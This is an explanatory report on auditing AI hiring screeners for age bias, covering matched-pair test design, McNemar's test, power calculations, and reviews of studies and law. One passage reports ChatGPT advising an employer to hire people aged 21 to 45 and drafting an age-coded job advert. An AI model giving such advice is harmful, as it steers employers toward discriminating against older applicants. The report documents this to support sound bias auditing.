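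Keita and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both started from the same public collection of 2,484 CVs. In all but one, the words "Company Name" replace the employers' names. These CVs may well be in a model's training data, perhaps alongside papers about bias. Names like Lakisha Washington are also famous from the original Boston and Chicago experiment.

Castleman and colleagues address the overlap with training data by using current job adverts and writing new CVs for each one. An auditor can repeat this whenever a new model comes out. It doesn't fully solve the problem, because a new CV can still look artificial. Showing a model two CVs that differ only in graduation year makes the test obvious, which is another reason to score them separately.

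The auditor can also ask the model, in a separate request, whether each CV looks like a real application or part of an experiment. If the age gap is much smaller among the CVs that the model classifies as artificial, the overall result probably understates the bias. A cooperating employer could provide a better check by letting the auditor change the dates on real past applications and run them through the employer's usual prompt.

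### Testing a model or testing a product

In the experiments described so far, the auditor controls the model's prompt. This resembles a recruiter pasting CVs into a chatbot, and Castleman and colleagues suspect that many smaller companies and government agencies use general-purpose models without adapting them. But many employers buy a screening product, in which the language model is only one part.

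An AI hiring product might convert the applicant's file to text, extract the dates and skills, reject anyone who fails a required question, score the rest and show a recruiter the top twenty. Age could affect the result at any of these stages. For example, software that keeps only the first two pages of a CV would cut more from an older applicant's history than from a younger one's.

Adding a single stage to the screening process can change what an audit finds. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) compared the scores models gave to full CVs with the scores they gave to model-written summaries. Scores for the full CVs showed small, consistent differences between groups, with black and Hispanic women tending to score higher and white men lowest. Scores for the summaries didn't show the same directional pattern.

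A hiring product may not use a general language model. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), by a vendor's researchers, compares several well-known language models with the vendor's own matching model, trained on real hiring data. Auditing GPT-4o would not test that product. For products that do use a language model, Roy and colleagues argue that an organisation should assess the whole configured system, including its screening rules, prompts and output format.

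To test a whole product, the auditor submits CVs as files, as an applicant would, and records which ones reach the recruiter. This method shares some problems with the postal method. The software may treat two near-identical CVs as duplicates, so each applicant needs a different email address and phone number, assigned at random with respect to age. If the system is live, recruiters may spend time on people who don't exist. A test copy with the employer's real settings avoids this, if the vendor agrees to supply one.

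Testing the whole product shows what happens to applicants, and testing each stage separately helps explain why. If the product rejects 58-year-olds more often than younger applicants but its language model scores both groups equally, the auditor can then compare the extracted records to see whether the software dropped a job or miscounted the years.

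## How many matched pairs does an audit need?

An audit with too few matched pairs will often miss a real age gap, and an employer may then present the result as evidence of fairness. Requests to a language model are cheap, so an auditor could run as many pairs as the budget allows without working out how many are enough. But a very large audit can also mislead if it reuses the same few CVs thousands of times.

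A study's power is its chance of detecting a real gap of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%. They count a gap as detected if it is significant at the 5% level, meaning that a screener with no preference would produce a gap that large at most 5% of the time.

### Why only discordant pairs count

Suppose a screener advances 10% of younger applicants and 8% of older ones. A set of 1,000 matched pairs might turn out like this:

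| | Older applicant advanced | Older applicant rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Younger applicant advanced | 61 | 39 |
| Younger applicant rejected | 19 | 881 |

Across the 1,000 pairs, younger applicants got 100 callbacks and older applicants got 80. Both applicants advanced in 61 pairs and neither did in 881, so these pairs don't contribute to the gap. It comes entirely from the 58 discordant pairs, in which only one applicant advanced. The younger applicant advanced in 39 of these and the older in 19, a difference of 20 callbacks, or 2 percentage points.

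If age made no difference, each discordant pair would be as likely to favour one applicant as the other, like a coin toss. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) derives McNemar's test from this fact. If $b$ pairs favour the younger applicant and $c$ the older one, chance alone typically moves $b - c$ about $\sqrt{b+c}$ away from zero, so the test statistic, before squaring, is

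$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

Anything above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level. Here $z$ is $20/\sqrt{58}$, or 2.6.

Gao and colleagues also subtracted 1 from the difference between $b$ and $c$, a common correction that changes almost nothing with so many pairs. For GPT-3.5-turbo, $z$ is 13.62 with the correction and 13.65 without it. In a small audit, the correction can change whether the result is statistically significant. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compared five versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and no true difference. The corrected version and the "exact" version, which calculates the coin-toss probabilities directly, wrongly found a difference only about 2% of the time on average. Tests that strict also miss more real differences.

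In one medical study they re-analysed, the discordant pairs split 16 to 6. The plain test gave a p-value of 0.033 and the exact test 0.053, so only the plain test was significant at the 5% level. They recommend the mid-p version of the exact test, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. It gave 0.035, and its false-positive rate did not exceed 5% in any of the scenarios. Düvel and Kopiez (2022) prefer the exact test in their guide for psychologists, *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory*, but the mid-p version looks like the better choice for a small audit.

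If a model always gives the same answer to the same input, and two CVs differ only in graduation year, a single discordant pair proves that the year changed a decision. McNemar's test is still useful for testing whether such changes mostly hurt older applicants across jobs and CVs like those in the audit.

### The sample-size formula

To plan an audit, researchers can score each pair +1 if only the younger applicant advances, −1 if only the older one does, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the gap, $\delta$. If $d$ is the share of discordant pairs, those in which only one applicant advances, the variance of the scores is $d - \delta^2$, or $d$ when there is no gap.

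With $n$ pairs, the measured gap has to exceed $1.96\sqrt{d/n}$ to be significant. The measured gap varies around the true one with a standard error of $\sqrt{(d-\delta^2)/n}$, and it will clear that threshold 80% of the time if the true gap is 0.842 standard errors above it. Solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{\left[1.96\sqrt{d} + 0.842\sqrt{d-\delta^2}\right]^2}{\delta^2}$$

The manual for *power pairedproportions*, a command in the statistics package Stata, uses essentially this formula and credits it to a 1987 paper by Connor.

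For a 2-point gap ($\delta = 0.02$) and GPT-3.5-turbo's discordant share of 5.8% ($d = 0.058$), the formula gives about 1,140 pairs, or 2,280 CVs. If the auditor instead compared unmatched groups with callback rates of 10% and 8%, each group would need about 3,210 applications, or 6,420 in all.

Matching helps because two versions of one CV usually get the same answer. If the answers within a pair were unrelated, 16.4% of pairs would be discordant at these callback rates, and the formula would require about 3,220 pairs, nearly the same as the number of CVs needed in each unmatched group. In a similar example in Stata's manual, with 100 pairs and success rates of 53% and 43%, power rises from 35% to 87% as the correlation within pairs increases from 0.2 to 0.8.

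The table shows how many pairs an audit needs for 80% power.

| Discordant share | 1-point gap | 2-point gap | 4-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2,350 | 590 | impossible |
| 5.8% | 4,550 | 1,140 | 280 |
| 10% | 7,850 | 1,960 | 490 |
| 20% | 15,700 | 3,920 | 980 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of pairs needed, and doubling the discordant share doubles it. The gap can't be larger than the discordant share, so one cell is marked "impossible".

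These figures are for a two-sided test, which can detect a preference for either group. A one-sided test, which can detect only a penalty against older applicants, needs fewer pairs. For an audit where 20% of pairs are discordant and those pairs split two to one, Düvel and Kopiez calculated one-sided sample sizes in four ways and got 269 to 299 pairs. The two-sided formula above gives about 350. The extra pairs are worthwhile because most of the newer models that Gao and colleagues tested favoured black names, and a model could favour older applicants too.

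Running the formula the other way gives the minimum detectable effect, the smallest gap that an audit of a given size would detect 80% of the time. It is approximately

$$\delta_{\min} \approx 2.8\sqrt{d/n}$$

*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), a study of AI systems that answer questions about videos, points out that the smallest gap a test can reliably detect depends on which two things are compared as well as on the number of pairs. In Gao and colleagues' audit, all fourteen models judged 24,024 pairs, but among the newer ones the number of discordant pairs ranged from 547 for Gemma-4-31B to 3,643 for Llama-3.1-8B. The smallest gap the audit could reliably detect was therefore about 0.27 points for Gemma and 0.70 points for Llama. It would have missed a smaller gap in Llama more than one time in five.

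### Guessing the discordant share in advance

The formula requires a value for $d$ before the audit begins, when the auditor usually has only a rough idea of it. For GPT-3.5-turbo, $d$ was 5.8%. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, human employers favoured one race or the other for 11.9% of advertisements, though each advertisement received four CVs rather than two.

Medical researchers have the same difficulty. In *Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test*, Schepers, Brannath and colleagues (2026) describe a solution for a trial of two operations for childhood glaucoma. They count the discordant patients in a first batch and use that count to calculate how many more patients the trial needs. They don't look at which operation did better, so checking the count doesn't raise the false-positive rate. In simulations that aimed for 80% power, the method achieved between 83% and 85.5%,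 even when the discordant share differed from the planned one. However, trials that paused after only 15 patients ended up with 96 on average, compared with 79 for those that paused after 60.

This is easy to copy with a language model. An auditor might run 300 pairs and have a script report only the number of discordant ones. If the script reports 30, the share is 10% rather than 5.8%. An audit meant to detect a 2-point gap then needs 1,960 pairs, so the auditor runs another 1,660.

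For a fixed gap, the table above shows that an audit needs fewer pairs when the discordant share is low. But a screener that rarely treats the two applicants differently can't have a large gap in percentage points. If a screener advances 1% of each group, at most 2% of pairs can be discordant, and the same limit applies to one that advances 99%.

If the younger applicant wins two out of three discordant pairs, about the same as GPT-3.5-turbo's split on race, an audit needs around 70 discordant pairs for 80% power. That takes 1,200 matched pairs if 5.8% of them are discordant, but 14,000 if only 0.5% are. With five or fewer discordant pairs, as Schepers and colleagues note, the exact test can never reach significance. Even if the younger applicant won all five, the p-value would be 6.25%, the chance of a coin landing the same way five times in a row, which is above the usual 5% threshold.

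If a screener passes or rejects nearly everyone, the auditor can choose CVs closer to the borderline, which produces more discordant pairs. The result then describes borderline applicants, so the auditor also has to estimate how many of the employer's real applicants are borderline. The auditor can instead analyse the model's scores, if it gives them.

### What counts as a separate observation

The formula assumes that each pair adds new information. Repeating a pair at temperature zero breaks that assumption, because the model should return the same two answers every time. If an auditor runs a discordant pair 100 times, the 100 to 0 split will look like overwhelming evidence of bias under McNemar's test, even though the audit contains only one independent observation.

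At a higher temperature, repeats show how often the model advances that particular CV, but not how it treats other CVs. In a side experiment, Keita and colleagues collected 784 salary estimates from GPT-4o-mini, all from eight CVs. The estimated effect of a male name and pronouns was $63, with a range from −$563 to $729. In their main analysis, each CV had twelve versions, and they treated the CV as the unit, averaging the differences within each one before running any pooled test.

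Job adverts create the same problem. Two pairs that apply for the same job face the same requirements and company description, so their results may resemble each other. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the values (+1, 0 or −1) of pairs at the same advert. With $m$ pairs per advert, the required number of pairs grows by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

With four pairs per advert and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1.9, so instead of 1,140 pairs an auditor needs about 2,160, spread over 540 adverts. Using more pairs per advert reduces the number of adverts needed, but at this correlation, detecting a 2-point gap still takes about 340 adverts, even with unlimited pairs for each.

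The 0.3 is only an illustration, and the auditor should estimate the value from the data. In Gao and colleagues' study it seems to have been close to zero. Treating GPT-3.5-turbo's pairs as independent gives the same range for the gap as the researchers got by resampling whole postings. Their four pairs per posting had independently drawn names and work histories, which may explain the low value. An auditor who sends the same base CV in all four pairs shouldn't expect a value that low.

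Reusing base CVs saves writing time, but it makes many pairs depend on the same few work histories. If 20 CVs each go to 100 adverts, a quirk in one CV affects 100 of the 2,000 pairs. The auditor then has to allow for overlap between pairs that share a CV as well as pairs that share an advert, for example by clustering standard errors by both.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60% too small. With standard errors that small, a test that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time would do so 24 to 43% of the time. The paper corrects for this by resampling whole questions rather than individual rewordings of them. The equivalent in a hiring audit is to resample whole adverts or CVs.

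An employer with 50 kinds of job can have all 50 tested. If the conclusion covers only those jobs, the choice of adverts adds no uncertainty, but the choice of CVs still does, because the employer will receive many that the auditor didn't write.

### Scores, ranks and shortlists

An audit of scores usually needs far fewer pairs than an audit of yes-or-no decisions. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the score differences within pairs, the number needed is

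$$n = 7.85\left(\frac{s}{\delta}\right)^2$$

where 7.85 is $(1.96+0.842)^2$. Detecting a 1-point gap when $s$ is 5 points takes about 200 pairs. In Keita and colleagues' study, the salary gap between male and female versions was between 0.12 and 0.37 of a standard deviation, depending on the model and recruiter role. Detecting the larger gap would take about 60 CVs and the smaller one about 550.

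The effect of a score gap on decisions depends heavily on the employer's cut-off. The next table assumes that each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 and that older applicants score 1 point lower on average than younger ones. The impact ratio is the older group's selection rate divided by the younger group's.

| Cut-off | Younger advanced | Older advanced | Gap in points | Impact ratio |
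|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the younger group's average | 50.0% | 46.0% | 4.0 | 0.92 |
| 10 points above it | 15.9% | 13.6% | 2.3 | 0.86 |
| 20 points above it | 2.3% | 1.8% | 0.5 | 0.79 |

As the cut-off rises, the gap in percentage points shrinks and the impact ratio gets worse. Halving the number of interviews could therefore make the same screener look better on the gap but worse on the ratio, so an auditor should report both at the cut-off the employer uses.

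Recording only who advances past a cut-off also discards information. With $s$ at 5 points and the middle cut-off in the table, an auditor who did this would need about 1,400 pairs to detect the gap, seven times as many as with the scores. It therefore makes sense to use the scores to establish that a gap exists, then apply the cut-off to estimate how many applicants it affects.

Rankings need a slightly different experiment, because an applicant's place depends on who else applied. The auditor can take 99 past applicants for a job, add the older applicant's version of the CV, and have the tool rank all 100. Then the auditor swaps in the younger applicant's version and ranks them again. The outcome is the difference between the two places. For a top-20 shortlist, a place from 1 to 20 counts as a callback, and McNemar's test applies as it does to any other yes-or-no result. Pairs that compete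 in the same pool of applicants share whatever is unusual about it, so the pool has the same role here as the advert had above.

### Several ages, many models and occupations

An audit that tests ages 31, 41, 51 and 61 could compare each older version with the youngest, but that makes three tests, each of which uses only half the data. If the auditor expects a steady decline, it's more efficient to work out one slope per CV. For scores $y_1$ to $y_4$, from youngest to oldest, the slope in points per decade is

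$$\frac{-1.5y_1 - 0.5y_2 + 0.5y_3 + 1.5y_4}{5}$$

Scores of 70, 69, 66 and 63 give −2.4. The auditor then tests whether the average slope across CVs differs from zero.

A slope can miss patterns other than a steady change with age. A screener that marked down 31- and 61-year-olds by the same amount would have a slope of zero, for example, and recruiters on Liepin became noticeably less interested at exactly 40 and 50. For yes-or-no decisions, Cochran's Q test extends McNemar's to three or more versions of a CV and tests for any difference between them. It ignores the order of the ages, so it has less power to detect a steady decline than a test of the slope.

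An audit that makes three age comparisons in each of 20 occupations runs 60 tests, and a perfectly fair screener would fail about three of them on average at the 5% level. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 95%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For Gao and colleagues' fourteen models the threshold was 0.0036, so two gaps with p-values of 0.041 and 0.019 were not significant. With 60 tests the threshold is 0.0008, and each test needs a little over twice as many pairs to keep 80% power, about 2,500 instead of 1,140.

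Two other methods give up less power. *evalci* (2026), a software package for comparing language models, offers both. Say an auditor tests five occupations and gets p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.020, 0.035 and 0.300:

- Bonferroni compares every p-value with 0.01, so only the first is significant.
- Holm's method compares the smallest with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4 and so on, stopping at the first failure. Two are significant.
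- The Benjamini-Hochberg method compares the smallest with 0.01, the next with 0.02 and so on, and accepts everything up to the last one that passes. Four are significant.

Holm's method limits the chance of even one false alarm, which suits an auditor who plans to accuse a particular product of bias. Benjamini-Hochberg limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings, which is good enough for deciding which occupations to examine more closely. Either method has to cover every comparison, as it does in *evalci*, not just the published ones.

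Corrections for multiple testing can also help an employer hide a gap. A vendor that split its audit into 60 small tests and corrected for all of them would probably find nothing significant. Choosing a single pooled test in advance as the main result prevents this, and the tests by occupation can then serve as follow-up.

### Showing that a gap is small

A non-significant result doesn't show that a screener is fair. In an audit of 100 pairs, for example, the screener might favour the younger applicant in four pairs and the older one in two. The 2-point gap is far from significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 points in favour of older applicants to 7 points against them, so the audit is too small to support a conclusion either way.

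An equivalence test is designed for this situation. Before the audit, the auditor decides how large a gap would be too small to matter, say 1 percentage point either way. The screener passes only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies within those bounds. (The interval is 90% because the procedure is equivalent to two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level.) This reverses the burden of proof, because a small audit produces a wide interval and the screener fails. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses this approach, with bounds fixed in advance, to check whether a model's behaviour has changed.

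A screener with no gap and a discordant share of 5.8% needs about 1,240 pairs for an 80% chance of passing with a 2-point margin, and nearly 5,000 with a 1-point margin. Gao and colleagues ran enough pairs to use the 1-point margin. Even if GPT-5.4-mini had as many discordant pairs as Llama-3.1-8B, the most of any newer model, the 90% interval around its racial gap of −0.14 points would run from about −0.55 to 0.27. It would therefore pass with a 1-point margin, which is a much stronger finding than "not significant".

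Choosing the margin is the hard part. One percentage point is a small difference if a screener advances half of all applicants. But if it advances 2% of younger applicants and 1.2% of older ones, the 0.8-point gap falls within a one-point margin even though older applicants are 40% less likely to advance. For a screener that advances few applicants, the auditor should set the margin as an impact ratio instead.

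Pooling occupations can also let a biased screener pass. A screener that favoured younger applicants by 3 points in half of all occupations and older applicants by 3 points in the other half would have an average gap of zero, and with enough pairs it would pass easily. To rule that out with a 1-point margin, the auditor needs roughly 5,000 pairs for each group of occupations.

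## What have tests of language models found about age?

Researchers have run few tests of age bias in language models, and the results are mixed. One experiment found that the training that turns a raw model into an assistant makes it less likely to call back older applicants. Another found that models favour old-sounding names for some jobs and young-sounding names for others. When researchers asked ten models to agree or disagree with statements about older workers, most models' answers slightly favoured older workers. However, ChatGPT has advised an employer to look for people aged 21 to 45. Some of these tests compared applicants, while others involved no applicants.

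### Callbacks before and after post-training

*Monocultural Biases* (2026), by Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, is the test closest to a field study because it measures callbacks. It compares ten post-trained language models with their base models, which have only learned to continue text. Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) cite the experiment in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* as evidence that a graduation year can lead a model to discriminate.

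Post-trained models were 3.6% less likely than their base versions to call back older applicants, and the shift was negative in eight of the ten models. That split could be due to chance, since at least eight of ten models would move in the same direction about 11% of the time if post-training were equally likely to push a model either way.

The 3.6% also comes from comparing two versions of a model, not older and younger applicants. If the base model favoured older applicants, post-training could reduce that preference and leave the model neutral. To learn whether a screener disadvantages a 61-year-old, an employer still needs to know the gap between age groups in the post-trained version.

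Post-training is also the suspected cause of the shift towards black names that Gao and colleagues found in newer models. If both explanations are right, post-training has helped black applicants and hurt older ones. So an auditor can't infer how a model treats age from how it treats race.

The researchers' main concern was that many employers might use similar models and reject the same people. Suppose ten screeners each reject half of all applicants. All ten will reject only about one applicant in 1,000 if they decide independently, but half of applicants if they always agree. In the experiment, the rate of such systemic exclusion rose from 5.6% for the base models to 17.3% for the post-trained ones, for which it ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across combinations of demographic traits. The researchers think the growing agreement comes mostly from traits such as skills and college major, so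 age probably doesn't drive it.

### Old and young names

Kamruzzaman and Kim ran a true matched-pair test, though without CVs. They tested GPT-4o and five small open-weight models (Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and DeepSeek-R1 7B). They gave each model the first names of two candidates of the same race and sex and told it that the candidates had identical qualifications, experience and background. The model had to pick one for a particular job.

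Kamruzzaman and Kim used 117 names that Americans associate with people under 30 or over 45. They matched young and old names by race and sex, which gave 893 pairs, and compared each pair for 30 jobs, making 26,790 comparisons. In half the jobs, such as chief executive, judge and school bus driver, the median worker is over 45. The other half, such as waiter and cashier, were meant to have a median age under 30. This half also included software and web developers because people associate those jobs with youth, although their median ages are about 39 and 40.

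All six models mostly chose the older name for the older half of the jobs, and the preference was strongest for judges. Five of the six mostly chose the younger name for the younger half, while the sixth, DeepSeek-R1, preferred older names almost regardless of the job. There were a few exceptions, such as GPT-4o favouring older names for cafeteria attendants. The preference was statistically significant for most jobs, including 25 of the 30 for Llama and Qwen and 29 for Gemma.

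Those significance tests treat every pair as a separate observation, but the pairs reuse the same names. Each older white woman's name appears in 21 pairs for every job, and all 17 pairs of Black women use the same older name, Purlie. If a model selects against the name Purlie for some reason other than age, it will choose the younger Black woman in all 17 pairs. The list has only four older Black names, so the results for Black applicants rest on very little evidence.

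Names also have associations besides age. When the researchers asked for reasons, Gemma chose Donald over Hunter for chief executive because the name suggested an older generation with more experience and authority. But Llama chose Hunter over Arthur for a food preparation job, partly because hunters are good at gathering food. An auditor who used only the name Hunter could easily mistake this association for a preference for younger applicants.

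The name effect may also be much weaker in ordinary screening. The model had to choose between two candidates that the prompt described as equal, so the name was almost the only thing it could use. The researchers excluded the 1,202 cases in which GPT-4o refused to answer. The earlier test of ethnic cues showed that a gap can disappear when a model is allowed to declare a tie instead of having to choose one candidate.

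In follow-up tests, the researchers paired candidates who differed in sex as well as in the age their names suggested. The models mostly chose the woman, and the age pattern disappeared. When the candidates differed in race and the prompt stated their race, most models chose younger names for every job. This may not be an age preference, because 32 of the 36 Black names on the list are young ones, so a model that preferred Black candidates would nearly always pick a young name.

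### An audit that mixes age with other traits

*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for auditing the software that employers use to rank applicants. Language models write a neutral CV and then nine versions with added details about the person. An embedding model ranks the CVs against a job description. The paper's example used five jobs with 100 candidates each.

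Five of the nine versions describe an older applicant, but each also changes something else. One is an older woman who lives far away and speaks English as well as French. Another is an older man with a disability who speaks Arabic. No two versions differ only in age, so the published results do not isolate the effect of age.

The researchers could still estimate an age effect if each trait adds a fixed amount to the score whatever the other traits are. The nine versions would then give enough equations to solve for all nine trait effects. A better design would add a tenth version that changes only the age.

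A bigger problem with the ranking is that the software ranks each version only against other applicants given the same version, so an older woman with a disability competes with 99 other older women with disabilities. If the software subtracted the same amount from every older applicant's score, the order within that pool would stay the same, and every measure based on rank would show no effect.

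Between 1.6% and 3.2% of candidates moved into or out of the top ten, depending on the version. These figures compare candidates within pools, so they can't rule out a general penalty for being older. Such a penalty could appear in the scores, but all nine versions scored higher than the neutral one, by 0.0013 to 0.0074 on a scale from 0 to 1. This gives no sign that the software penalised older people, but the effect of age can't be separated from the other effects.

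### Agreeing or disagreeing with a statement

In *BiasLab*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked ten models for opinions rather than decisions. They tested the statement "Organizations benefit more from hiring younger workers than older workers" and the same statement with "older" and "younger" swapped. Each model gave 720 answers, 30 per statement in each of 12 languages.

Strong agreement counted as +2 and strong disagreement as −2. The researchers reversed the sign of the answers to the mirror statement and then averaged all the answers, so a positive score means a preference for younger workers and a negative score means a preference for older workers. Nine of the ten models scored below zero, from −0.09 for GLM-4.7 Flash to −0.77 for Llama 4 Maverick, though most of the scores were small. The tenth, MiMo V2 Flash, scored +0.07, which is not significantly different from zero.

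The published averages for each statement give a clearer picture if the sign for the mirror statement is switched back, so that a minus always means disagreement:

| Model | "Younger is better" | "Older is better" | Lean towards older workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −1.47 | −0.91 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.92 | −0.43 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −1.12 | −0.03 | 0.55 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.94 | +0.59 | 0.77 |
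| MiMo V2 Flash | −0.88 | −1.02 | −0.07 |

GPT-5.2 and most of the other models disagreed with both statements, and disagreed more strongly with the one favouring younger workers. Only Llama 4 Maverick agreed on average that organisations benefit more from hiring older people.

Guey and colleagues interpret the mirror-statement scores differently, as weak agreement that older workers are better, and they say Llama rejects both claims. This interpretation conflicts with their own scoring rule. GPT-5.2's overall score of −0.28 is the average of −1.47 and +0.91, so the sign of the +0.91 must already have been reversed, which means it represents disagreement. In their results on the four-day working week, they read the same column as the rule requires.

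The 720 answers are also less informative than 720 independent answers would be. The 30 repetitions changed only the instructions before and after the statement, so each model answered only 24 different questions, two in each language. The researchers sensibly base their conclusions on the size of the effects rather than on p-values.

### Asking for an age group

Alysia Blackham, a legal scholar at the University of Melbourne, posed as a technology employer who wanted workers with "enthusiasm and new ideas" and asked ChatGPT directly what age group to employ (Blackham 2026, *Over 45 and looking for a job?*). ChatGPT suggested people aged 21 to 30 and those aged 30 to 45, but no one older.

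ChatGPT then offered to write a job advert, and the result included phrases such as "fail fast" and "a fresh perspective". In the field experiment by Burn, Firoozi and colleagues, adverts with phrases linked to age stereotypes attracted younger applicants. A chatbot that writes adverts could therefore lead fewer older people to apply, before any screening, though nobody has tested whether these phrases have that effect.

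When Blackham repeated the question some months later, ChatGPT suggested people in their "30s–50s". The difference might reflect a change in the model or ordinary variation between replies, and one answer from each date isn't enough to tell which. The question also assumes that some age group suits the job best. To find out how much the wording matters, a researcher could ask about the same job many times, replacing "enthusiasm and new ideas" with "reliability and good judgement" in half the prompts.

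### CVs that ChatGPT wrote and then rated

In October 2025, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan published a study in *Nature* of how the internet and language models portray men and women of different ages. According to Science News' *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger*, they used 16 female and 16 male names and had ChatGPT write almost 17,300 CVs for each sex across 54 occupations. The women in these CVs were on average 1.6 years younger than the men and had less experience.

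The researchers then had ChatGPT score the CVs from 1 to 100. Older men got the highest ratings, according to Stanford University's *Researchers uncover AI bias against older working women*. Science News reports that young men scored lower than young women, so the advantage of being male depended on age.

The first stage is a fair test of how a name affects the CV that ChatGPT writes, because only the name has to differ. The second stage doesn't isolate age or sex. If ChatGPT gives Matthew Owens ten years' experience and Allison Baker eight, then scores him higher, the extra two years could explain the whole difference. To find out whether ChatGPT scores older women lower, a researcher would have to take one CV, put each name on it, and change the graduation year separately. ChatGPT was also rating its own writing, which models tend to rate more highly, but this applies to the men's and women's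 CVs alike.

The study still matters for people who use a chatbot to write their own CVs. If ChatGPT fills gaps in a woman's work history with less experience than it would give a man, the CV could hurt her chances with any employer, even one whose screener ignores age and sex.

The association probably comes from online text and images. The researchers analysed about 1.4 million images and videos, in which women looked younger than men, especially in prestigious occupations such as doctor and chief executive. Text showed a similar pattern. Yet census data show almost no age difference between working men and women in the United States.

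An auditor who pools men and women could miss a pattern like this one, because a bonus for older men and a penalty for older women could cancel out. An age audit should therefore report the gap for each sex. Separate reporting also matters because field experiments have found stronger evidence that employers discriminate by age against women than against men.

### Why the directions disagree

The table sorts the tests by how age entered and what the model had to produce.

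| Study | Source of the age difference | Model's output | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Monocultural Biases* | Graduation year | Callback | Post-training shifted models against older applicants |
| Kamruzzaman and Kim | First name | Choice between two candidates | Depended on the job |
| Yashwant and colleagues | Added details, mixed with other traits | Similarity score and rank | No separate age result |
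| Guey and colleagues | Statement about age groups | Agreement or disagreement | Slightly towards older workers |
| Blackham | Question about age groups | Advice | Towards younger workers, then the middle |
| Stanford University, on the *Nature* study | CVs that the model invented | CV, then a score | Older men rated highest |

These outputs can be inconsistent even within one model. Developers have good reason to train models to reject a general claim that younger workers are better, because it sounds like prejudice. Screening a CV doesn't involve any such claim, so a model that rejects it can still give a lower score to a CV with a graduation year of 1983. Advice differs from both because a user who asks the model to recommend an age group has implied that age is relevant.

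Keita and colleagues provide the best evidence that a model's apparent bias can depend on which output is audited, though for sex rather than age. They had GPT-4o-mini estimate salaries, list suitable jobs and write recommendations for male and female versions of the same CVs. Acting as a regular recruiter, the model estimated salaries that averaged $899 more for the male versions. The job lists differed between the sexes, but men's lists contained only slightly more managerial jobs. The written recommendations used warmer language about women. An audit of the job lists alone would have suggested much less bias than an audit of the salaries.

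The kind of job also explains some of the disagreement. Blackham asked about a technology employer, and most of the models in the name study preferred younger names for software developers, so those two results are consistent. The statements in *BiasLab* mention no job, and a model that favours older judges and younger waiters might well express almost no age preference about workers in general.

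### What the results say about current models

Most of the evidence comes from models that have since been replaced. The name study used models from 2024 and early 2025, and five of the six were much smaller than the leading commercial ones. The *Nature* study used ChatGPT as it was before October 2025. *BiasLab* covers newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, but measures only opinions. The comparison of base and post-trained models works mainly for open-weight models, because companies seldom release the base versions of their commercial models.

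None of this shows how a current model treats a 61-year-old's CV, and age gaps could reverse between model generations, as racial gaps did.

Ul Haq and colleagues tested two more recent models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, on 572 real CVs in 11 occupations, adding a line that revealed sex, ethnicity or region of origin. They didn't test age, but their results show how hard an age gap might be to detect. They first had the models score the unchanged CVs seven times and compared each run's top five in each occupation with the top five by average score. On a typical run, 29.6% of the shortlist was different for GPT-6 Luna, or about 16 of the 55 places across all occupations, and 18.3% was different for GPT-6.1 Sol.

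Adding the demographic line removed part of the original shortlist for both models, between 24.5% and 50% for Luna and between 3.7% and 14.8% for Sol. Rerunning the same CVs changed 29.6% of Luna's shortlist and 18.3% of Sol's. All but one of Luna's 22 results were above its rerun figure, mostly by less than ten points, and all of Sol's were below its own. The researchers regard the changes from the demographic line as comparable to those from ordinary reruns. The line had no statistically significant effect on either model's scores.

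The researchers also tested JEV, a "decision model" that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. JEV's scores hardly varied between runs, and it showed small but significant demographic effects, up to 0.37 points out of 100. GPT-6 Luna may have effects of the same size that are hidden by the variation in its scores.

According to the sample-size formula for scores, an auditor who scored each CV once would need about 1,900 matched pairs to detect a 0.37-point gap with GPT-6 Luna, 230 with GPT-6.1 Sol and 30 with JEV. These numbers account only for variation between runs. Averaging several scores for each CV would reduce the number of pairs needed. An auditor who tested age on 572 CVs with one run of GPT-6 Luna could easily miss a gap that the same audit of JEV would find.

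## What must be proved under age-discrimination law, and how far does a paired test go?

If a screener scores a CV lower when the graduation year changes from 2013 to 1983, that suggests unlawful age discrimination but isn't enough to win a legal case. American law gives older people two kinds of claim, disparate treatment and disparate impact. A paired test gives strong evidence of disparate treatment but only partial evidence of disparate impact. European and British law use similar categories, but employers there can sometimes justify even open age discrimination.

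### Who the American law protects

The Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 (ADEA) forbids employers with 20 or more workers to refuse to hire someone because of age. It also covers employment agencies and unions. It protects only people aged 40 and over, and the Supreme Court held in General Dynamics v. Cline (2004) that it doesn't stop employers from favouring older workers over younger ones. A screener that marks down 31-year-olds therefore doesn't break the ADEA, and neither does one that prefers 61-year-olds to 45-year-olds.

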